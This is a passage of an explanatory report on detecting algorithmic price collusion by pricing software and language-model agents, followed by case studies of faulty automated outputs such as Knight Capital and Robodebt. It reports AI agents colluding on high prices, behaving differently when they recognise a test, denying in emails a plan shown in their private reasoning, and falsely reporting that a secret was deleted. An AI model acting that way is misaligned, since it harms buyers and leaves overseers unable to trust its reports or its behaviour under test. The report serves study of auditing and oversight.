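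The original audit required the program to use every possible price occasionally, so an innocent shop that always charges 2.99 and never 3.00 would fail. In the revised version, the auditor pessimistically assumes that each untried price would have sold as much as the nearest lower price the seller did try. If the seller tried no lower price, the auditor assumes that every buyer would have bought from that seller.

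A seller therefore has to try different prices to show that it is not colluding. If it has charged 1.33 in every round, the auditor must assume that a price of 1.30 would have attracted every buyer and earned 0.30 instead of 0.08, so the seller fails the audit even though it was competing all along.

The amount of data is a bigger obstacle. The audit is reliable once the number of rounds, T, satisfies

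T ≥ 2 × ln(2k²/α) × (k × p̄/r)² × (1/π + 1)²

where k is the number of possible prices, p̄ is the highest of them, r is the threshold, α is the accepted chance of error, and π is the probability of the price the program uses least. Suppose there are ten possible prices up to 3.00, a threshold of 0.05, an accepted error of 5%, and a minimum probability of 1% for each price. The formula then gives about 61 billion rounds.

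That figure is an upper bound, so the estimate might be accurate much sooner. But the error margin in the last step is just as cautious, so even a seller with no regret could not pass the audit before about 15 billion rounds. At one price a second, that would take almost 500 years. Hartline and colleagues acknowledge that the requirement is large and suggest the audit for online markets with very frequent sales. Even in those markets, the audit would be practical only with an estimation method that needs far fewer rounds.

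### Collusion that leaves little regret

Giving the seller the benefit of the doubt about its costs can also let colluding sellers pass the audit. The table shows the regret an auditor would calculate if all four sellers charged 2.05, depending on the cost the auditor accepts. The true cost is 1.00.

| Accepted cost | Best price against rivals at 2.05 | Regret per round |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.61 | 0.154 |
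| 1.25 | 1.72 | 0.069 |
| 1.50 | 1.87 | 0.016 |
| 1.75 | 2.05 | 0 |

If the authority can't rule out a cost of 1.75, the monopoly price passes as perfect competition.

A seller charging more than the competitive price can pass a regret test if the test assumes the wrong cost, even when nobody lies about costs. Hartline and colleagues ran two Q-learning sellers with correctly entered costs of 0.10 and 0.20. The programs mostly settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, compared with 0.50 and 0.55 in the most profitable competitive outcome. The first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost, which would fail a threshold of 0.006, but about 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.30, which would pass. A vendor could narrow the range of costs that a test has to consider by logging the cost each seller enters into its software, though a seller could then enter a false one.

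Some high prices leave little regret even when the auditor knows the cost. If two firms divide up products, as the language models in Lin and colleagues' experiment did, each has no rival in its own market, so its high price is its best reply. High prices that result from differences in repricing speed are almost as hard to detect. In the earlier example of a weekly and an hourly seller, both charge more than the Nash price, but the hourly seller has no regret and the weekly one has less than 0.02 a round. Sellers can also pass the audit by ignoring information that would have led them to charge less.

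Innocent sellers can also fail the audit. The GPT sellers that drifted to 3.00 in Lee's experiment would fail by a wide margin, although they had only priced badly. A shop that charges low introductory prices to win regular customers would also have regret, because the calculation leaves out future sales. Hartline and his co-authors reply that good pricing programs are readily available, so a profit-seeking firm has no sensible reason to use a bad one. That reply is fair for badly designed software but not for introductory offers.

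The auditor needs no records from a seller's rivals, which makes the audit attractive to a platform such as eBay or Airbnb that recommends pricing software to its sellers. The platform could ask vendors to prove that their programs have low regret before recommending them.

### Tests on a copy of the program

A tester can run the program in a *sandbox*, an isolated copy of the market. The tester loads the program with its recent memory, forces only one rival's price down for a round, and records the program's response. For comparison, the tester runs another copy from the same starting point without the price cut. Language models can give different answers to the same input, so the tester has to repeat the experiment many times.

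The size of a program's response to a rival's price cut can help distinguish collusion from competition. If all four sellers charge 1.33 and one drops to 1.20, the most profitable reply for each of the others is about 1.32, so a competitive program should hardly react. A program that follows Harrington's rule would drop its price from 2.05 to 1.33 after any cut and stay there even if the rival immediately went back to 2.05.

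A rival's reply in the first round after a forced price cut can be misleading on its own. In the founding experiment by Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello, both programs had been charging 1.78 when the researchers forced one to cut to 1.62. The other went to about 1.54, but that was also its most profitable immediate reply, so it doesn't prove punishment. The price before the cut is more revealing, because a seller that always made its most profitable immediate reply would never have stayed at 1.78. A tester should also vary the size of the cut, and Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's results are a reason to force some prices up as well and to try undercutting for longer than one round.

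Like a ban on punishment, sandbox tests miss high prices that don't depend on retaliation, such as those from resetting or from price experiments that happen to coincide. Programs that keep learning are also hard to test, because by June the program may behave differently from the copy tested in March.

Hartline and colleagues add that a pricing program can receive far too many combinations of inputs to test them all. They cite the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's observation that testing can reveal bugs but never prove that there are none. A firm could also hide collusion from the tester, as Volkswagen hid its cars' real emissions. A language model might hide collusion without being designed to, since Andon Labs' agents often detected that they were in a simulation. An authority could publish one standard test so that firms know what to expect, but this would make the test easier to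 recognise.

### Prompts, code and settings

Inspection works best when the offence is written explicitly in code or prompts. A line of code that sends rivals' private data to a pricing model is evidence regardless of the resulting price, and so is a prompt that tells an agent to match a named competitor. Learned collusion leaves no such clear evidence, because a neural network's code specifies how it calculates, but its behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers that no inspector can read as a strategy. Hartline and colleagues also point out that code review requires expensive experts and may expose trade secrets.

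An authority could instead ask firms for a mathematical proof, checkable by computer, that their programs obey a formal rule. Hartline and colleagues list this as a possible regulation. But somebody would first have to define collusion precisely enough for a proof, which would probably be hard given the disagreements over punishment and regret.

Prompts are easier to read than code, but they don't determine the price. GPT-4 sellers given Fish and colleagues' sales wording charged 1.69 on average. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, DeepSeek-V3.1 sellers given the same prompt charged about 1.40. The Nash price was 1.47 in both markets.

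Bichler and colleagues warn that auditors have to examine how a firm has installed the model, as well as the prompt and the model itself, because some installations led to high prices and others to competition. Auditors would have to know whether the model receives a full price history or a summary, whether it receives rivals' prices, how often it makes a decision, what notes it keeps, and whether it chooses one price or a set of probabilities. A firm could alter any of these after the inspection without changing the prompt or the model.

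The inspector would need the same details about rivals, because Bichler et al. found different price patterns when models that were installed differently competed with each other. A single seller normally doesn't have this information, though a vendor that serves several competitors may.

Collusion agreed between people can also depend on a software setting. In the British poster case, the "ignore list" in Trod's repricer would have looked harmless to an inspector who read only the program. The emails showed why GB eye was on the list.

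### Reading a language model's reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. If a pricing agent wrote that it was keeping its price up so that its rival would do the same, an investigator would have strong evidence of collusion. However, the written reasoning might not be accurate, since models sometimes leave out what influenced their answers.

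In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) studied whether accurate reasoning goes together with competitive prices. They tested nine models in the two-seller market and eight of them with three sellers. All the sellers in a market used the same model. Each model had six to ten runs with two sellers and six with three, and each run lasted 300 rounds. Half the runs used a prompt that asked only for long-run profit, and the rest added a reminder that lower prices may attract a competitor's customers.

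Lee and Park measured two kinds of faithfulness. One of them, *structural faithfulness*, is how closely the causal claims in a model's reasoning match the market data. In the two-seller runs, another language model listed every causal claim, such as a claim that the competitor's price affects the seller's own profit. Lee and Park kept the claims that appeared in at least 5 of the 300 rounds. They then tested which of the actual prices, sales and profits helped to predict which others, and scored the match between the claimed links and these predictive links from 0 to 1. With three sellers, they compared the rivals each model mentioned with the links between the sellers' actual prices.

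*Intent faithfulness* compares the aims expressed in the reasoning with those implied by the prices. Lee and Park used keywords to label the reasoning in each round as competitive, cooperative or neutral. They labelled the price competitive if it was below the rival's last price, cooperative if it was above, and neutral if it was about the same. The intent gap is 0 if each label occurs equally often in the reasoning and the prices, and 1 if the two share no labels.

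| Model | Collusion index, two sellers | Structural faithfulness, two sellers | Intent gap, two sellers | Collusion index, three sellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.36 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.86 | 0.03 | 0.19 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | −0.30 | 0.86 | 0.33 | −0.55 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | −0.82 | 0.77 | 0.46 | −0.68 |
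| Gemma 9B | −0.89 | 0.68 | 0.33 | not tested |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | −1.13 | 0.70 | 0.41 | −0.59 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | −2.20 | 0.67 | 0.35 | −1.57 |

GPT-5 described the causes of its prices most accurately, but earned more than the competitive profit in both markets. Claude Sonnet 4.5 earned the most and described these causes poorly, but its stated aims matched its prices closely. Neither the accuracy of a model's explanations nor the match between its stated aims and its prices distinguished the models with high profits.

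A seller's account of its pricing can be accurate even when the pricing is harmful. For example, a seller could write "my rival is at 1.90, so I will stay at 1.90 and avoid a price war", and then do so. It would be honest about keeping prices high, so an auditor who looked only for contradictions between its statements and its prices would not flag it.

Lee and Park conclude that monitoring a model's reasoning cannot serve as a safeguard on its own, which seems right. Their subtitle makes the stronger claim that such monitoring "cannot detect collusion", but they did not test whether anyone could identify the collusive runs from the reasoning. Their results suggest that a reader might have identified some of them. The collusive Claude models stated cooperative aims, while none of the six open models, most of which priced very aggressively, used any cooperative language. In Andon Labs' tests,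 too, Fable 5's private reasoning revealed a plan to match competitors' prices that it had denied in its emails.

The scores should be treated with caution. Sonnet's average index with the profit prompt was 1.04, although the maximum is 1. Lee and Park give the two-seller profits as 0.183 at the Nash price and 0.316 at the monopoly price, but the demand formula gives 0.223 and 0.337. If they calculated the index from their stated profits, sellers charging the Nash price would score about 0.30, so Haiku's 0.37 would be close to the competitive level and Mistral's 0.18 would be below it. Their three-seller benchmarks are nearly correct, and with three sellers all three commercial models also earned more than the Nash profit.

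The measure of intent is also crude. Two sellers that always charged the monopoly price would count as neutral, because their prices would be equal. Lee and Park recommend adding tests of actual prices and of how agents respond to hypothetical moves by rivals. A seller can also leave investigators with less to read by turning off step-by-step reasoning, as Lee did in his four-model experiment.

### Remedies once collusion is found

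The simplest way to discourage a language model from colluding is to add a sentence to its prompt. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared a prohibition in the prompt with enforcement from outside the agent. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* makes a similar comparison using DeepSeek-V3.1 in the two-seller market. One group of sellers received a warning that an antitrust regulator was monitoring the market and might impose penalties. A second group received no warning but lost part of its profit when prices stayed high. A third group faced an additional seller that chose random prices between about 1.43 and 1.52.

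Each remedy was tested in seven runs with each of Fish and colleagues' prompts. The table covers the last 50 rounds. Its index is based on prices instead of profits, and equals 0 at the Nash price and 1 at the monopoly price.

| Remedy | Average price, profit wording | Price index, profit wording | Runs above Nash price, profit wording | Average price, sales wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 0.57 | 7 of 7 | 1.40 |
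| Warning | 1.58 | 0.24 | 6 of 7 | 1.45 |
| Penalty | 1.51 | 0.08 | 3 of 7 | 1.43 |
| Random third seller | 1.33 | −0.37 | 0 of 7 | 1.29 |

With the profit wording, the warning removed more than half of the price premium, but prices in most of those runs stayed above the Nash price. The warning also seems to have barely changed how often the models wrote about price wars. The study reports a drop from 1,610 such sentences to 503, but the first count appears to come from 42 runs and the second from 14, which would be about 38 sentences per run without the warning and 36 with it.

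The penalty brought prices closer to the competitive level even though the agents had no direct information about it. The penalty follows an earlier model by Harrington in which a fixed fine leaves a stable cartel's price unchanged, while damages that grow with the overcharge lower it. In each round, the simulated regulator calculated a probability of detection from prices over the last 25 rounds, multiplied it by a running total of recent overcharges, and deducted the result from the profit reported to the agent.

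If both sellers had charged the monopoly price throughout, each would have earned 0.337 a round and lost about 0.163 to the penalty. The remaining 0.174 is less than the 0.223 they would earn by competing. But at a price of 1.65, each would have kept about 0.27 after the penalty, so moderate overcharging would still have been more profitable than competing. The DeepSeek sellers didn't settle at that price, but more capable sellers might. A real regulator would also have to estimate the Nash price before penalising anyone for exceeding it, so mistakes about costs or demand would make the fines too high or too low.

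Adding a random seller lowered prices the most, partly because a third seller takes customers and makes the market more competitive. The Nash price for the two language models fell from 1.47 to 1.39, but they charged less than 1.39. The new seller may have disrupted their coordination, or they may have misjudged the changed market. An authority can't easily create a new competitor in most industries, although a platform might be able to attract one.

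The ranking of the remedies is tentative because the study used one model and seven runs per condition. Its statistical tests compare the two prompts under each remedy, not the remedies with each other. The gap between the prompts was no longer statistically significant under either the warning or the penalty, but with so few runs the tests could easily miss a real difference.

Vendors could also change the pricing program. Hartline and colleagues describe a proposal by Sylvain Chassang and Juan Ortner to attach a monitoring program, or "pricing wrapper", to a seller's existing software so that the combination has no regret. For language models, a vendor could switch to the summary-based installation that produced competitive prices in Bichler and colleagues' experiments. This has been shown to work only when both sellers use it.

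## Case reports of faulty outputs

Faulty outputs are usually easier to recognise than collusion, but some of the best-known faults ran for weeks or years. Another lost a firm $460 million in under an hour while its senior staff watched.

### Two pricing rules that fed each other

Two simple pricing rules raised the price of a biology book on Amazon to $23.7 million. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's new one. Each cycle multiplied both prices by about 1.268 (0.9983 × 1.270589), so they doubled roughly every three days.

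Eisen recorded one of bordeebook's earlier prices as $3,536,675.57. Eight more cycles multiply that by 6.70, which comes within $50 of the recorded peak. (Chiodo and Müller (2025), in *The Problem of Algorithmic Collisions*, give profnath's factor as 0.9963, but that would have produced a peak of only about $23.3 million. The Scholarly Kitchen agrees with Eisen's figure.)

Each rule makes sense by itself. Profnath presumably had a copy and wanted to be the cheapest seller by a small margin. Eisen guesses that bordeebook had no copy. It had far more customer ratings than most sellers, so some buyers might pay extra to order from it, and it could then buy profnath's copy and keep the difference.

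If one seller charges *a* times its rival's price and the rival charges *b* times the first seller's, a starting price of p₀ becomes p₀ × (ab)ⁿ after n cycles, so the growth rate per cycle depends only on the product *ab*.

| First seller's factor | Second seller's factor | Product | A $20 price after 100 cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9983 | 1.270589 | 1.268 | About $420 billion |
| 0.99 | 1.0101 | 1.000 | $20 |
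| 0.99 | 1 | 0.990 | $7.32 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.980 | $2.68 |

If the product of the two rules' multipliers is above 1, the price grows without limit, and if it is below 1, the price falls towards zero. Neither rule refers to the seller's cost or to what a buyer would pay, so neither corrects the price. If the product is exactly 1, the price stays where it is, but small disturbances can move it either way, much as the GPT sellers in Lee's experiment drifted above the monopoly price.

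The last row of the table is the most worrying for ordinary shops, because undercutting the cheapest rival by 1% is a normal rule. Two sellers following it would take a $20 product down to a penny in about 380 cycles. They would have about a year to notice if prices updated once a day, but only a little over six minutes if they updated once a second.

The book's price rose slowly by computer standards, yet nobody at either firm stopped it for a long time. If bordeebook's price started near $135, where it ended up after the correction, it would have taken about 51 daily cycles, or seven weeks, to reach the peak. A would-be buyer in Eisen's lab came across the prices by chance, and profnath cut its own to $106.23 on 19 April, the day after the peak. The error probably cost almost nothing, since nobody would buy a book at that price.

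### Prices that fell to a penny

People buy goods that are priced far too low. On Friday 12 December 2014, between 7pm and 8pm, the prices of goods from many independent shops on Amazon's British site dropped to as little as 1p. The shops all used RepricerExpress, automatic pricing software from a firm in Derry, Northern Ireland, which advertised it as "risk free and safe in every way".

Channel 4 News' *Online sellers badly hit after Amazon 1p glitch* (2014) reports that one video-games retailer had already shipped £10,990.78 worth of goods, for which customers had paid £146.59. Another seller lost his whole stock in under two hours. Fortune's *Businesses livid as software glitch causes their stock to sell* (2014) reports that a fancy-dress company put its losses at over $30,000.

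Shoppers quickly spotted the error and had a strong incentive to keep buying. PYMNTS's *UK Amazon Glitch Prices Thousands Of Items At One Penny* quotes an observer who listed mattresses, headphones and batteries, all at 1p. The trade site ChannelX (2014) describes a customer who bought an incense holder she didn't need.

The software firm had a fix in place by 8pm, but restoring the old prices took a few more hours, according to its chief executive's statement in Bold (2014). Amazon cancelled most of the orders but could not recall goods that had already left the warehouse.

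A single error in the shared software seems likelier than hundreds of separate price wars, because so many unrelated products fell in price in the same hour. A feedback loop whose price multipliers had a product below 1 is also possible, and Fortune describes a "self-reinforcing loop" in which the software kept lowering prices. On the Sunday after the fault, it was still unclear whether the firm had found the cause.

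A milder fault at another repricing company lasted much longer. Informed (2018) reported that a small update to its repricer on 3 April 2018 made one of its pricing strategies keep cutting prices until they reached the minimum each seller had set. The fault affected about 200 users. A customer was the first to report it, two days later, and the engineers' first patch that afternoon failed because they had misjudged the cause.

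The sellers' minimum prices limited the damage here but probably also delayed its discovery. Sellers would notice that a price of 1p was wrong, but they could easily mistake a price at the bottom of their approved range for a normal response to weak demand or competition.

### Algorithmic collisions

Chiodo and Müller call accidents like the one with the book *algorithmic collisions*. Each program works as its designer intended, but harm results when the programs interact in a shared environment, often without either designer knowing about the other program. They compare it to a dinner party that one of them attended. The host thought it rude to leave a guest's plate empty, and the guest thought it rude to leave food on a plate, so the host kept serving and the guest kept eating until somebody explained the problem to both.

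The case reports treat algorithmic collusion as a related problem and define it more narrowly than economists do, as systems working together to break rules. Under the economists' definition, collusion and faulty outputs can look alike from within the system, because in both cases each program responds sensibly to what the other does. They differ in where the interaction settles and whether the programs' owners like the result.

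Chiodo and Müller worry about how fast the opportunities for collisions increase. Among N systems there are

N(N − 1)/2

possible pairs. Two systems form one pair, 20 form 190, and 40 form 780, so doubling the number of systems roughly quadruples the number of pairs. They suggest that if the number of unmonitored systems rose fiftyfold in five years, the number of interactions would rise about 2,500-fold.

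That is an upper limit, and probably a very loose one, because the formula counts every possible pair, including systems that never interact, such as a bookseller's repricer and a petrol station's. Among 1,000 systems there are 499,500 possible pairs. If each system interacts with at most ten others, no more than 5,000 of those pairs ever interact, and that number grows only in proportion to N. The formula also leaves out accidents that need three or more systems at once, and it doesn't measure how many interactions go wrong. It is therefore a poor basis for a forecast, though it does give a good reason to find out which systems are connected.

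### Knight Capital and the missing counter

On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Chiodo and Müller count this as a collision between programs inside one company, but it is easier to understand as a single program that had lost its instruction to stop. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, traces the fault back nine years. (Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.)

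Knight's order router split each customer's order to buy or sell shares into smaller orders and sent them to different exchanges. Power Peg, an old function in the router, had kept a running count of the shares traded and stopped sending orders once the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005, it moved the counter to an earlier point in the program without retesting Power Peg. From then on, switching Power Peg on would have started an endless stream of orders.

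In July 2012, Knight added code for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code reused the on–off setting that had once activated Power Peg. A technician installed it on seven of Knight's eight servers but missed the eighth. No second person checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

Starting at about 8:01am, an internal system sent a group of Knight's staff 97 emails that referred to the router and described the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff did not generally read them as they arrived. Nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30 or used them to diagnose the fault afterwards.

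Power Peg then turned 212 small customer orders into 4 million trades, nearly 19,000 for each order. Another part of Knight's system had registered that the orders were complete, but that information never reached the router. By the time the orders stopped, Knight held about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. The trading also affected other investors. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading while the price moved by over 10%.

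Staff at Knight were watching throughout, and senior staff saw positions build up as soon as the market opened, in an account with a $2 million limit. Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could block an order. The monitoring screen did not display the limit or sound an alarm, and it lagged when trading was heavy. The account also collected trades from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the positions had come from.

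Suspecting the new code, Knight Capital's engineers removed it from the seven servers where it was working correctly. This made the problem worse because those servers still contained the Power Peg code, and they began to repeat orders too.

This is a case of human-on-the-loop oversight, and it shows how little such oversight can do. The staff had the authority to disconnect the router but no procedure for deciding when to do so, and orders kept going out while they looked for the cause.

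Knight had also had a less costly warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend drill and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm corrected that desk's system but did not check whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. Its compliance review had concluded that its controls met the SEC's market access rule, which required safeguards against this kind of error. Knight paid $12 million to settle the charges, in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under that rule.

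### The Flash Crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the main American share indices took 36 minutes to fall by about 9% and almost fully recover. Many programs reacted to the same falling prices, and then to one another's reactions. No single program had gone wrong the way Knight's did.

The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, a joint report by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. It begins with a mutual fund company that wanted to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 index, worth about $4.1 billion. The company used a program that sold contracts at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

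High-speed trading firms bought many of the contracts and soon began reselling them, mostly to each other. In one 14-second period, these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. Their trading raised the volume, and the fund's program responded by selling faster. The fall ended after the futures exchange's software halted trading for five seconds.

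As buyers withdrew, some orders in individual shares were filled at placeholder quotes that dealers had never expected anyone to accept. Some shares traded at a penny and others at $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades.

The futures exchange challenged the official explanation, saying that the fund's orders had made up less than 9% of the volume while the program was running. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko et al., 2017) found that the high-speed firms' trading pattern did not change when prices fell. This fits the idea of a collision rather well, since the firms' programs were doing what they did every day.

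In 2015, American prosecutors also charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his home in London, with placing large orders that he meant to cancel, to give a false impression of selling pressure. He pleaded guilty the following year. Chiodo and Müller say his orders helped trigger the crash, although the official 2010 report did not mention him. But he had placed such orders on many other days without a crash. Whatever triggered it, the market must already have been fragile enough for a small disturbance to do great harm.

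Chiodo and Müller imagine a similar accident in an electricity grid. In their example, several power companies each control their customers' car chargers, and each company's software calculates that 2am is the quietest time to switch them on. Because they all choose 2am, it becomes the busiest time. No company has made an error that it could find by testing its own software.

### A wrong rule applied to hundreds of thousands of people

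From 2015 to 2019, under the Robodebt scheme, the Australian government used an automated calculation to decide that people had been overpaid welfare, and then demanded the money back. In July 2023, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme reported that the method was neither fair nor legal.

Welfare payments in Australia depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but the tax office held an annual figure. Robodebt divided that figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in every fortnight, unless the person proved otherwise.

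As a simplified example of the error, suppose someone earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and receives a benefit of $550 a fortnight for the other half. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. This person correctly reports no income while unemployed and owes nothing. But the annual income of $26,000 averages $1,000 a fortnight, and at that income the benefit would have been only $100. The calculation therefore produces an overpayment of $450 in each of 13 fortnights, a debt of $5,850.

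Averaging gives the right answer for someone with a steady wage all year, but it fails for people whose income varies, who are the most likely to need benefits for part of a year.

When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it found that the government had wrongly claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million of it. The Royal Commission also heard from the mothers of two young men who died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

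The recipients noticed at once, and by early 2017 their complaints were national news, but the scheme continued for almost three more years. One reason is that it put the burden of proof on recipients, who had to find payslips from years before, so each complaint became a dispute about one person's paperwork. Some people won at a tribunal, which ruled that averaging alone could not establish a debt. The government did not appeal the rulings, which remained unpublished and bound nobody else, and the calculation stayed the same for everyone who had not complained.

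Officials also had legal advice from 2014 that the method was doubtful unless the law changed. According to the Royal Commission, they misled the Ombudsman, the official who investigates complaints against the government. The practice ended in November 2019, when the government conceded a test case in the Federal Court.

Robodebt is an exception to the usual contrast between faulty outputs and collusion, because each letter looked like any other debt notice and the error brought in money. The government had counted the expected repayments as savings in its budget, so Robodebt, much like the programs of Harrington's booksellers, was doing well by the only measure anyone checked. Unlike the booksellers, however, the government had people writing to tell it that something was wrong.

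### Language-model agents

Agents that run on language models make less repetitive errors. In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic and Andon Labs describe how a Claude model ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop's value fell from $1,000 to under $800. The largest single drop came after the agent bought a batch of metal cubes, which staff had requested as a joke, and sold them at a loss. For a time, it also told customers to send payments to an account it had made up.

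The agent also gave a discount to Anthropic's staff, who were nearly all of its customers. When one of them pointed this out to the agent, it agreed and announced a plan to end the discounts, but within days it was offering them again.

In a second phase, which Anthropic reported in December 2025, newer Claude models ran the shop with better tools and made a profit in most weeks. Anthropic had added another agent as chief executive to impose some discipline, but this agent approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Staff sometimes found in the morning that the two agents had spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence".

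In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents their own email accounts, file storage and chat access, and invited twenty researchers to spend two weeks trying to break them. One researcher deliberately created a loop by telling two agents to answer each other's messages, adding a comment and a new question each time. The exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. During the exchange, the agents designed a procedure for coordinating with each other, which no one had asked them to do.

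Sixty thousand tokens is roughly 45,000 words, so the bill was probably small. It stayed small because each message produced only one reply. If the researcher had given the same instruction to three agents, and each had replied to every message from the other two, the number of messages would have doubled every round and passed a million in the twentieth.

Some less dramatic results may matter more to anyone who runs such agents. In another test, a researcher asked an agent to keep checking a file that the checking would alter. The agent started two background programs with no stopping condition and said the setup was complete. When asked what would happen with ten such files, it correctly listed wasted resources among the problems, but it left both programs running and offered to build a larger version. An earlier, simpler monitoring request had caused no trouble because the agent stopped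 after about three minutes when nothing had changed.

The researchers got the idea for these tests from a false alarm. An owner saw two agents replying to each other, panicked and shut one down, but a person had been prompting them every few messages. Someone who sees only the messages can evidently make the opposite mistake to Knight's staff and stop a system that was never out of control.

An agent can report success when it has failed, so its reports need to be checked against the actual result. When a researcher pressed one agent to delete an email containing a secret, it wiped its local email setup and reported that the secret was gone. The owner found the message still in the mailbox on the provider's website. The agent had only destroyed its own access to email.

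### Faults that go unreported

The cases differ enormously in speed and cost, and the two are barely related.

| Case | How long it ran | Known cost | Who noticed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon book | About seven weeks, if it began at a normal price | Probably almost none | A would-be buyer |
| Penny prices | One hour | Over £10,000 for one shop | Shoppers |
| Informed's repricer | At least two days | Not published | A customer of the software firm |
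| Knight Capital | 45 minutes | Over $460 million | Senior staff |
| Robodebt | Over four years | A$1.76 billion in false debts | The people billed |
| Agents' conversation | At least nine days | About 60,000 tokens | The researchers who started it |

In four of the six cases, people outside the organisation noticed the fault before its owner did. Faults that owners catch early usually go unreported, so a collection of published cases will always make owners seem worse at monitoring their software than they are.

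The same problem makes it impossible to tell how common these faults are. Eisen doubted that his lab had found the only upward price spiral on Amazon, and he was surely right, but nobody has counted the others. Shapira and colleagues say they were not trying to estimate failure rates, because one example is enough to prove that a weakness exists. Their researchers were also trying to cause failures, unlike most users.

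Published cases probably also give a distorted picture of which faults are most common. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all absurd prices become public, but only one in a hundred wrong prices that look plausible. Ten reports of absurd prices and one of a plausible wrong price would then point to 20 absurd prices and 100 plausible ones, so the rarer fault would account for most of the published cases. The real proportions are unknown. The firms that run the software hold most of the information that would help, in their records of blocked orders, rejected prices and refunds. Informed published its report, but a firm that corrects an error before its customers notice has little reason to do the same.

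## Stopping faulty outputs in time

An owner who wants to find faults before customers do might assign someone to watch the software. Chiodo and Müller give three reasons why this often fails: a fault may develop too fast, there may be nobody in a position to see it, or people may get used to it.

### Why people miss faults

If the two Amazon booksellers' programs had repriced ten times a second instead of once a day, the price of a $20 book would have passed $2 million in under five seconds and the annual economic output of the United States in under twelve.

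Other faults develop slowly, but no single company can see them on its own. Chiodo and Müller's example is *model collapse*, in which generative AI trained on other systems' output becomes less varied and less coherent. Developers collect training data from the internet, where all their systems' output ends up, and no company can reliably identify what the others' systems wrote. Researchers did not identify the problem until 2024, more than a year after the release of GPT-3.5.

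People can also get used to a fault that they can see. On social media, a program recommends slightly more distressing material, the viewer's interests shift, and the program responds to the shift. A shopkeeper could similarly get used to a price that rises by 1% a day, even though it would be almost 38 times as high after a year.

None of this fully explains what happened at Knight Capital, whose staff had 45 minutes and 97 warning emails. Another part of the problem is *automation bias*, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) divides the resulting errors into errors of commission, where people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, where they miss a problem because the software did not flag it.

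The evidence for automation bias is substantial but mixed. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) cites a meta-analysis in which wrong advice from clinical software made a wrong judgment 26% more likely. The safety report describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 people, who corrected fewer of an AI system's errors when doing so took extra effort. However, *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared West Point with the general public and found a rate of automation bias of no more than 9% in either group, though it measured only errors of commission.

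*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The four all tested experts on tasks from their own work, while many of the nine used paid online workers, who had little reason to check the advice. Someone who approves hundreds of prices a day is probably more like the online workers than like an expert deciding a single case.

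Research cited in *Trusting the Tool* found that people rely less on a machine's recommendation when they are asked to decide before seeing it. But Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act only requires providers of high-risk systems to enable human overseers "to remain aware" of automation bias, according to *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025).

### Plausibility limits

A *plausibility limit* blocks any output outside the range that the owner considers possible. Suppose a repricer may not charge more than three times the median of its own prices over the previous 30 days. The Amazon book's price rose by 26.8% a day. It would have reached 2.59 times the normal price after four days and 3.28 times after five, so the limit would have blocked the fifth increase. (The result is the same at Chiodo and Müller's slightly lower rate of 26.6%.) If bordeebook started at $135, its price would have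 stopped at about $349. Profnath's price would then have settled just below that, even without a limit of its own.

But the median moves with the price, so this limit works only against fast growth. The table assumes one price change a day.

| Daily growth | Day on which the limit blocks a rise | Highest price reached from $20 |
|---|---|---|
| 26.8% (the Amazon book) | 5 | $52 |
| 10% | 12 | $57 |
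| 8% | 15 | $59 |
| 7% | Never | No maximum |

A price that rises 7% a day stays just under a ceiling of three times its median, and a $20 product costs about $8,800 after 90 days. A floor at one-third of the median has the same weakness. Two sellers who each undercut the other by 1% lower their prices by about 2% a day, which would never trigger the floor. A range based on what the seller paid for the product would stop both the rise and the fall, because that amount does not change with the price.

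Fixed limits like these would also have prevented the 1p prices on Amazon. They would not have stopped Robodebt, because many of its false debts were for believable amounts. Fixed limits also sometimes block correct prices, for instance when an author wins a prize and the last copy of a book is now worth four times as much. Such a false alarm does the bookseller little harm, since a person can approve the price by hand.

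### Limits on rate and exposure

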